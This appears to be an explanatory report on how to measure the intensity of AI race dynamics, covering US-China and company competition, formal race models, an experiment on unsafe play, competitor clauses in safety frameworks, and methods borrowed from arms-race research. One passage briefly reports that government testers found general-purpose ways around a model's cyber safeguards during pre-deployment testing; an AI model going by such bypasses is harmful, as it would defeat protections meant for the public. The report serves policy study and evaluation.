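# Measuring the intensity of AI race dynamics

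## What an AI race is and who is in it

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states go faster, spend more or accept more risk because of what their rivals do or what they expect their rivals to do. American officials and executives began to speak of a race with China in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Commentators now also call the competition among American companies a race. Many researchers think racing makes AI more dangerous because a developer that stops to test a system may fall behind one that does not.

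AI developers are racing only if they hurry because of their rivals, and they have plenty of other reasons to hurry. Customers pay for better models, investors want a return, and extra computing power keeps adding capability. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* recorded that OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of the Grok models) all released new models in one week of July 2026. A race would produce a cluster like that, but so would three companies with similar chips and methods finishing similar work at about the same time. Telling the two apart requires knowing what OpenAI would have done if everybody else had stood still, which nobody can observe directly. Race intensity, meaning how strongly a developer's or a state's speed, spending and risk-taking depend on its rivals, therefore has to be inferred from indicators.

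### Companies against companies, states against states

The more recognisable contest is between frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for customers, investment and staff, but the larger prize is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build its own successor, so that a small lead might grow by itself. OpenAI now publishes a score for how much each model contributes to such work, and reported a gain of 16.2 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is aiming for fully automated AI that builds its own next generation in 2028, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The Center for AI Safety describes OpenAI as racing intensely with Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, made the same charge when he resigned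 from Anthropic in September 2026, in a post reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026).

The prize in a race between states is harder to define, and Americans disagree about it. One school expects the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a term that the Lowy Institute traces to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In this view, the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks, would soon have superintelligence, which would far exceed them. That country could then cripple an adversary's military command through cyberattacks, or pull so far ahead in science that nobody could catch up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls this the dominant narrative in Washington's AI policy circles, and it shaped the Biden administration's controls on chip exports.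 Several officials under President Trump, however, doubt that AGI is near and define victory by how widely American technology is adopted. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, said that winning meant a world running on American technology, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Chinese leaders have set a different target of bringing AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, in forms that officials can monitor and steer. VandeHei adds that both governments expect the country with the most powerful AI to set global standards and to lead economically and militarily in the coming decades.

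These differences matter for measurement because the same act can count as racing or as easing off, depending on the goal. A government that wants to reach AGI first should keep advanced chips from its rival, but one that wants the world to run on its technology has a reason to sell them. When the US government loosened its export rules to allow Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions, it eased off in the race to AGI but arguably competed harder for global adoption of its technology.

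### From training to release

Most indicators of racing relate to a particular stage of a model's development. The first stage is pre-training, in which a model is trained on a very large cluster of chips to predict text and other data. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with human feedback and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Staff can then start using the model, mainly to write code and run experiments, possibly well before outsiders know it exists.

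Safety evaluation overlaps with these stages. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before a model is released or widely used inside the company. The developer's own staff do most of it, sometimes with outside bodies. For example, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. During pre-deployment testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute found general-purpose ways around the model's cyber safeguards within hours. OpenAI says it fixed these before releasing the model to the public on July 9, about two weeks after announcing its work with the US government.

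Open-weight models have one more step, in which the developer posts the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and posted its weights on November 4. A company can withdraw a model it hosts itself but cannot recall weights that others have copied, so testing before posting the weights matters more.

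Spending on chips and data centres comes before training, testing time falls between the end of training and release, and release gaps record only the final step. These measures miss how developers use their models internally. A developer whose main aim is to automate its own research could race very hard without releasing anything.

### Who competes at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest publicly available models. Meta and SpaceXAI looked to be some months behind in July. Amazon's Ergo model reached the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after 177 days, by one index. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models), and the internet companies Tencent and ByteDance. No European company is near the top. In a summer 2026 newsletter for the think tank CEPA, Alina Polyakova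 rates France's Mistral as mid-tier at best.

The US and Chinese governments compete mainly by influencing these companies. The US government controls chip exports, asks for early access to some models and has drawn up a voluntary framework for vetting them before release. The Chinese government writes national plans, pays for computing centres and regulates what its developers may offer.

Estimates of how close Chinese developers are to the frontier depend on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps between four and 14 months. This is an estimate of lead time, the time a rival needs to match the leader's capability. An average over several years is a poor guide to the current gap. Epoch AI also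 found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by only four months. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is a rough but more current proxy for China's. In September, VandeHei estimated that China was about half a year behind, but conceded that there is no fully reliable way to measure the gap.

Comparisons of test scores vary much more widely. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% (Caixin Global, April 2026). In July the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models.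 Models can evidently be close on general benchmarks yet far apart in cyber ability, which matters a good deal to security agencies.

Published scores for the same model can differ even on one company's index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the model at 55 points on the company's own index, fourth of 215. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports 46 to 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, about 11 to 12 behind the leading closed models. A change of index version may explain the difference, but anyone tracking lead time should at least compare scores from the same version.

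### Whether China is racing toward superintelligence

Countries can be close in AI without racing each other, and many researchers doubt that China is in a race to AGI or superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and finds that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to get there first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) had already denied that an AGI race was under way. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly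 in the United States.

Part of the case that China's government is not seriously pursuing AGI rests on official documents. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has one cautious line about exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean more mundane general-purpose AI. The evidence on money and computing power is stronger. Transformer reports no concerted government move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led push for AGI would need. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised a total of around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The sceptic in the ChinaTalk dialogue *An anon asks the question* (2025) adds that a much-publicised Chinese "AI megaproject" came to $300 million, spread over dozens of small research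 projects.

These accounts are not fully independent of each other. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for their claim that American actors built the race narrative.

The opposing view has gained support. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the Party-state now regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary. In its account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. If so, the absence of a single giant state project is only weak evidence against this view. Alibaba's chief executive has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The argument from translation has also weakened. ChinaTalk points out that the 2026 plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose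 large models, so the term can no longer mean only those models. However, the same article finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine a slower path to AGI, through robots and contact with the physical world, rather than a sudden explosion in software.

More recent evidence is mixed. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suspects that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Chinese regulators have listed loss of control over AI among future risks since 2024, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.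 Officials who publish such warnings have plainly thought about superintelligence, but the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down.

Much of the disagreement arises because people conflate whether Chinese effort responds to American effort with what Chinese effort aims to achieve. There is fair evidence of a response in chips, where American export controls have given Beijing a strong reason to build its own supply. Polyakova cites an estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for computing power by 2028. Industrial policy would also have encouraged domestic chip production, so not all of this is racing. Evidence that the Chinese government is pursuing superintelligence is thin, but it is stronger for some Chinese companies. Judging by public information, China is competing hard on chips, cost and adoption, which Brookings describes as a different game from the American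 one.

### Why anyone wants the measurement

The most important use of measuring race intensity is to test the claim that racing erodes safety. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a developer that places enormous value on being first will cut the time, staff and money it devotes to safety research. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes cooperation on safety harder. Formal models of races support parts of this argument, but whether real developers behave this way is an empirical question. Testing it requires a measure of racing that excludes the harm being tested for. If an analyst counts short testing periods both as evidence of racing and as damage caused by it, the two will always appear together.

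Measurement would also help show whether a law or agreement has worked. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits of developers. Some people in the industry want to go further and deliberately limit how fast capabilities grow. If releases slowed after an agreement, researchers would need a baseline from before it to tell whether the cause was the agreement, a chip shortage, or a run of disappointing training results.

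Measuring the intensity of a race also helps to check what people say against what they do. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Overstating a race can help to start one, since Chinese leaders who do not want to race to superintelligence may feel compelled to if they believe the Americans already are. Understating a race can also do harm, because regulators would let companies set their own testing times, assuming that nothing was pushing them to cut testing short.

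## Deciding what would count as racing harder

A developer can race harder in some ways without doing so in others, so it helps to split race intensity into four parts. Speed is how fast a developer's capability grows. Effort is the money, staff and computing power it puts in. Risk accepted is the danger it tolerates to save time, for example by shortening pre-deployment testing. Reaction to rivals is how much the other three change in response to what a rival has done or seems about to do.

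Developers are racing only if they react to each other, however fast they move. Matching cuts in two developers' testing times, like the cluster of releases in July 2026, could come from rivalry or from a shared cause such as better automated tests. Two companies short of chips could advance slowly and still be racing if they matched each other's every move. Richardson's equations for arms races represent this reaction as a coefficient, the change in one side's effort caused by a one-unit change in its rival's effort, so a coefficient of zero means there is no race.

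*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much speed can come from motives other than racing. In Gan's model, companies hurry because they prefer earlier rewards, because they bear only part of the catastrophe risk they create, and because they want to beat each other to a commercial prize. Only the last motive is racing. In an illustrative calibration, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research spending, they take 69 months. The contest explains only part of this difference. On average, it explains 65% of the extra probability of catastrophe if going at full speed carries a 75% risk, and 44% if it carries a 25% risk. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies in the model would use half their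 computing power for research, rather than estimating it from what real companies do.

It is hard to tell whether one company is reacting to another, even when their releases are close together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so at most Anthropic reacted by moving its release date. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), some commentators suspect that American companies keep trained models in reserve to release in response to a competitor, but no public evidence confirms this.

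### How rivalry can turn into risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which rivalry leads teams to cut safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' systems pose no danger.

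A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the other teams. At *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, so it has no reason to cut safety. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, the added risk of disaster times the team's chance of winning. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

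If every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the gap *Δ* between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety more than *Δ* below the leader's. Once the leader's safety falls to *Δ*/*e*, the extra risk of disaster outweighs the benefit of winning, and the runner-up stops trying. The leader therefore settles at *Δ*/*e*, so the risk of disaster is higher when the gap is smaller. In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability.

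The table applies the formulas with *µ* = 1, which means a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the lowest ability to the highest.

| Probability of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
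| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every column. At higher values of *µ*, however, extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut safety in that case and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Lower enmity reduces the risk everywhere. The modellers were surprised that the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

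Later work supports the prediction about the number of competitors more firmly than the one about information. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources toward speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the smallest advantage settles the contest. It finds that states that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or cut corners if they discover they are close. Better information about rivals therefore doesn't reliably indicate either more or less danger.

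To apply the model, an analyst would want to know how many developers are within reach of the lead, how far the leader is ahead of the runner-up, how much time a developer saves by skipping tests, and how bad its executives think a rival's victory would be. Capability scores can be used to roughly estimate the number of developers and the size of the lead, but the evidence of enmity is mostly what people say. The model doesn't include time, so it represents harder racing only as lower safety, not as greater speed. It also assumes that teams respond to one another, so it cannot be evidence that real developers do.

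### How players reacted in an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for such responses in people. They recruited 471 participants online and paired them as companies developing the same technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A player who won or tied then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending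 on the version of the game.

Neither preregistered effect appeared. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The 10% version, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by a modest 0.32 to 0.34 standard deviations. Judging by the signs in the regressions, players chose Unsafe more often when it was less risky.

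The main findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. If a player's rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose it next were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the specification, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65% to 70%. In the type of regression the researchers had registered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

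The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title implies. In one specification, when both players had just played Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). In a simpler specification, the coefficient had the opposite sign (+0.106) and was not significant at the 5% level.

The researchers never ran a version without a rival, so they could not measure how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Since Unsafe paid better in every round, frequent Unsafe play would not by itself show racing. A change in a player's choice right after the rival's move is better evidence, although Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading it as cause and effect. Online players competing for small sums are also in a very different situation from a company's board. For real developers, the equivalent evidence would be dated decisions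 about safeguards. These would show whether one developer loosens its safeguards after another does, and whether developers who are behind do so more readily.

### The time before a rival can respond

In the experiment, players saw each other's moves after every round, but a frontier developer may use a model internally for months before its rivals learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled this delay in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed of capability progress between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's deployed capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm races by choosing speed 1 and paces by choosing speed *g*, deliberately limiting its progress so that safety work can keep up. Each new model stays hidden for a lag *L* before its developer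 deploys it.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. If models stay hidden for six months (*L*) and safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5), the lead is worth three months of full-speed work, and the rival cannot close it by racing once it finds out. Whether pacing survives this temptation depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, pacing fails at any lag because neither firm has enough to lose. If it is high enough, pacing can survive any lag. At intermediate levels, pacing can survive only if the lag is at or below a critical value, *L\**. Even when pacing can survive, two firms that expect each other to race will race.

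The quantity to measure is the time between a model's first internal use and when outsiders learn what it can do. An evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten this lag. A long lag shows that restraint is harder to sustain, but not that anyone is racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms that cannot restart once they stop, finds that a shorter lag is not always better. Slow detection can make perpetual racing self-enforcing in this model, but faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait until the other has stopped.

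This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about rivals is dangerous. But in their model, teams choose a safety level once and learn only how capable the others are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep watching what a rival does and respond.

The lag model also shows why reactions are hard to measure. Firms in its racing equilibrium go at full speed whatever the other has just done, so an observer would see no response. A developer already at its limit cannot speed up when a rival does. Its reaction would show only if the rival slowed down, so pauses and delays are especially informative.

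### Six tests for an indicator

Indicators vary in quality, and the same six tests apply to each.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Can the public see it, or only evaluators, governments or the company's own staff? |
| Frequency | How often does a new observation arrive? |
| Validity | Does it move with race intensity and not with something else? |
| Sign | Does a rise always mean more racing, or sometimes less? |
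| Comparability | Does it mean the same thing across developers and years? |
| Resistance to gaming | How cheaply can a developer change it without changing its behaviour? |

Validity is usually the hardest to establish, because it requires statistical identification, which means isolating the effect of rivals from everything else that affects a developer. Frequency also matters. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) put the typical time between one frontier developer's benchmark advances at about 2.6 to 4.8 months, so even an indicator that updates with every advance would yield only about three to five observations per developer per year.

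Competitor clauses in safety frameworks are a good candidate indicator because they directly describe how a developer may react to its competitors. A safety framework sets out the safeguards a developer will apply to dangerous capabilities, and a competitor clause lets the developer relax them if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 frameworks published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

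The clauses are highly visible, since anyone can read the frameworks, but readers can't tell from the text whether a company has ever used its clause. OpenAI says it would announce any such change to its safeguards, and an announcement would be much stronger evidence than the clause. The clauses do poorly on frequency because they seldom change. Anthropic's framework, for instance, had a narrow exception for extreme emergencies in 2023, gained a broader clause in October 2024 and kept it in the May 2025 revision.

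The clause is only a moderately valid measure of racing. A developer under competitive pressure would want one, but so might a developer that believed its own strictness achieved little once a similar, less protected model was available. Anthropic and OpenAI give roughly that justification, and no framework mentions competitive disadvantage. Adding a clause points fairly clearly to more racing, but deleting one is harder to interpret, since the company may have become less willing to react to competitors or only less candid about it. A further complication is that OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, which would limit how far it could lower them in response.

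The companies' documents are hard to compare. OpenAI's has a section headed "marginal risk", while Amazon's refers only to uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include competitors' models. Two people coding these documents could easily arrive at different counts.

The competitor clause's greatest weakness as a measure is that developers can easily game it. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed the line that September, though it kept a provision for adjusting security when comparable public models have weaker protection. The edit was easy to make, and outsiders could not tell whether anything else had changed. Analysts can reasonably use competitor clauses to record which developers have reserved the right to react to competitors,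 but not to score how hard they are racing.

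## Borrowing methods from the measurement of arms races

Scholars of war have tried to measure arms races since the 1930s. Most governments publish military budgets, so these scholars had better data than anyone has on AI, yet they disagreed for decades about which build-ups were races and whether races led to war.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, described an arms race between two countries with a pair of equations:

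d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of armament, usually measured by military spending, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The term *ky* is the first country's response to its rival's arms, which is to arm faster the more the rival has. The term −*ax* is the slowing effect of cost, which grows with the size of the arsenal. The constant *g*, which Richardson called grievance, covers every reason to arm that does not depend on what the rival has, such as ambition or an old territorial claim. For the second country, *l*, *b* and *h* correspond to *k*, *a* and *g*.

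The reaction coefficients are *k* and *l*. Each extra unit of rival armament raises the country's rate of arming by *k*. If the rival's level stays one unit higher permanently, the country's own level eventually rises by *k*/*a*.

The build-up levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that drag outweighs reaction. If *kl* is greater, each side's increase provokes a larger one and, with positive grievances, spending grows without limit.

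Suppose that *k* and *l* are 0.2, *a* and *b* are 0.4, and *g* and *h* are 10, with spending in billions of dollars and time in years. Then *ab* (0.16) is greater than *kl* (0.04), so the race is stable. If both countries start at $20 billion, each raises its spending at a rate of 4 − 8 + 10 = $6 billion a year. The increases slow, and both countries' spending settles at $50 billion. If the reaction coefficients *k* and *l* are 0.5 instead, *kl* is 0.25 and the race is unstable. Each country's spending then rises by $12 billion a year at the start and by $20 billion a year once both have reached $100 billion.

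Without any reaction to its rival, each country in this example would settle at $25 billion. Rivalry therefore accounts for half of the final spending in the stable case, even though spending does not grow without limit. Rapid growth early in a build-up is also weak evidence of whether countries are reacting to each other. At $5 billion, a country that ignores its rival raises spending by $8 billion a year, while one with a reaction coefficient of 0.2 and an equally armed rival raises it by $9 billion.

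Richardson's equations closely fit the military budgets of Europe's two alliances before the First World War, but he had only a handful of annual figures, and many other rising curves would fit them too.

### How a changed definition changed the finding

Richardson's equations describe an arms race but don't give a rule for deciding whether two countries are in one. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, provided a rule and used it to test whether arms races make disputes between major powers more likely to become wars. Scharre (2021) explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Wallace counted two countries as racing only if they were roughly comparable in strength and their rivalry, not domestic politics, caused abnormal growth in both countries' military spending at the same time. Spending normally grew 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in a race it grew more than 10%,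 and sometimes as much as 25%.

Wallace scored each pair of countries by fitting a smooth curve to each country's military spending and multiplying the two growth rates before the dispute. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics attacked both the score and the list of disputes. Because the score multiplies the two countries' growth rates, it can be high when only one country is building up its arms. Growth of 25% and 4% gives the same product as 10% on each side, although 4% is normal by Wallace's own standard. Erich Weede objected in 1980 that Wallace had split wars among many countries into pairs, so that each world war counted many times. Most of the 23 wars came from the two world wars.

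Diehl (1983), in an article also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce Wallace's scores. Diehl kept each dispute whole and required average growth on each side to pass a threshold. On this definition, three of 13 disputes that followed a race became wars, against nine of 73 others, a difference that could easily be chance. (The political scientist James Morrow, in a 1989 passage reproduced in *Literature Review* (2011), gives the first figure as three of 12.)

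Mike Horn's 1987 dissertation compared each country with its own past. A country counted as racing only if its spending grew faster before the dispute than its long-run average, and faster in the second half of that period than in the first. The results depended heavily on the length of the period. By Morrow's account, Horn's 1984 paper had found that at most nine of 15 six-year races and six of 13 twelve-year races ended in war. In the dissertation, more than half of the twelve-year races did, while the six-year version showed no significant relationship between races and war.

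Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by applying Diehl's and Horn's measures to several lists of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and significant for every combination of measure and list, and dropping the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. With Diehl's measure and the fullest list of major-power disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed a race became wars (26%, close to Diehl's 23%), compared with 17 of the 204 others (8%). Diehl had found no clear relationship partly because Diehl's list had only 86 disputes, a third as many as Sample's. Sample also found that many races that Wallace and Diehl had coded as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years.

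All these researchers started with disputes and looked backwards for arms races, so their data could not include a race that deterred any dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, instead started with pairs of countries that historians regard as strategic rivals. They looked for arms races between these rivals from 1816 to 1993, then checked whether disputes or wars followed. Races raised the likelihood of both.

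The documentation for a later dataset, *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, gives the rule Gibler and colleagues used to identify arms races. Both rivals must increase military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for at least three years, and the historical record must show that they were arming against each other. According to Mikelson's *Measuring Militarization and the Link with Interstate Conflict*, Gibler and colleagues judged 71 of their 108 cases competitive and 37 undirected, so without the historical check about a third of their "races" would have been false positives.

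Even a rule this explicit leaves room for error. Mikelson describes the threshold as 8% over three years, which is about 2.6% a year and slower than the growth Wallace considered normal, whereas growth of 8% every year compounds to 26%. The compiler of the later dataset also rejected some of the original cases, including China and Japan from 1940 to 1944, because they were already at war, and Ethiopia and Somalia in the 1970s, because Somalia appeared to have mobilised for only one year while Ethiopia was building up.

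| Source | Test for a race | Became war after a race | Became war otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | High product of the two growth rates | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | Average growth above a threshold on both sides | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | Diehl's test, with more disputes | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War* | Growth of 8% a year for three years, between rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

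Wallace's near-certainty of war after an arms race did not hold up, but the last three rows still show war two to three times as common after a race. This does not establish that the race causes the war. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious, since hostility may lead countries both to arm and to fight. According to Mikelson's summary, Colaresi and Thompson (2005) found the link before 1945 and after the Cold War, but not during it.

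### Whether military budgets respond to each other

Two countries' military budgets can grow at the same time without either country reacting to the other. To test for a reaction, economists estimate Richardson's equations from data. They model the change in one country's budget using its own previous budget, its rival's previous budget, and other influences such as national income. The estimated effect of the rival's budget is called the reaction coefficient.

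In studies of the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, each country's previous budget usually predicted its military spending better than its rival's budget did, because officials start each year's budget from the last one. The Soviet figures were also poor. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending in roubles, largely because it had revised its view of Soviet costs. Economists have found more evidence that India and Pakistan respond to each other's spending, but the results depend on the years studied and on how the economists treat the upward trend in both budgets.

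Greece and Turkey have attracted an unusual amount of this work. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou recount that a review of a decade of these studies found signs of an arms race from 1960 to the mid-1980s and of Greece reacting to Turkish spending, but little else. The review concluded that further studies of the same kind would yield diminishing returns. Researchers who looked only for mutual build-ups also disagreed. Some found them in 1934–1936 and 1975–1978, while others found none in the two countries' entire history.

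Nioutsikos and colleagues respond by dividing that history into periods of greater and lesser hostility. Within each period, they calculate each country's average growth in spending, which they treat as the growth needed for ordinary upkeep, and look for years when both countries exceeded their averages. They regard the results only as a list of years to examine for motives, because they think numbers alone cannot distinguish a race from a coincidence.

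Their best example is a naval contest between Greece and the Ottoman Empire. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government ordered two modern battleships. Greece ordered its own, but these would arrive later, so its prime minister and a senior general began considering attacking first. The First World War then broke out and Britain seized the Ottoman ships. Budget data might record the orders but would not show the plan for a preventive war, the most dangerous part of the reaction.

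However, their method can't detect a race that two countries run at a steady pace throughout a period, because the racing becomes part of the average and no year stands out. It would also miss Fudenberg and Koh's AI developers, who run at full speed whatever the other does.

### Applying the method to AI

An analyst of AI should identify the rivals before measuring their growth. Otherwise, the analyst could label any two companies that speed up together as rivals after the fact. Documents from before the period under study would be enough to select a pair if they show each side treating the other as a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify easily. The US and Chinese governments would qualify on chips, but much less clearly on superintelligence.

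The next requirement is abnormal growth on both sides, with a separate threshold for each company so that rapid growth by one is not counted as growth by both. A threshold of 8% a year would be useless in an industry where nearly every company grows much faster. Horn's test is more suitable because a company passes only if it is growing faster than its own past average and still accelerating. An industry average would be a poor baseline if the whole industry is racing, because the average would already include the effects of the race. Companies that use similar chips and methods but don't compete at the frontier might make a better comparison, although few of them have comparable resources.

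If growth passes this test, the analyst should also test for reaction in each direction. Greece seems to have responded to Turkey more clearly than Turkey did to Greece, and a developer that is behind may likewise respond to a leader that ignores it. The statistical evidence will be weak, because five developers have 20 reaction coefficients, one for each developer's response to each of the others. An indicator with three to five observations per developer a year cannot provide reliable estimates of that many. Dated internal decisions, like the Greek plan for war, would be better evidence of reaction than another regression.

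The analyst should also publish the data and fix thresholds, time windows and coding rules in advance. Someone who already knows when every model came out can find a window that makes the past year look like a race. Horn's results changed with the length of the window, and two readers of Gibler and colleagues' rule arrived at thresholds that differ by a factor of three.

Finally, researchers who look for racing only in the months before a safety failure will repeat the mistake of looking for arms races only before disputes, and will miss the races that did no visible harm.

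### Scharre's case against an AI arms race

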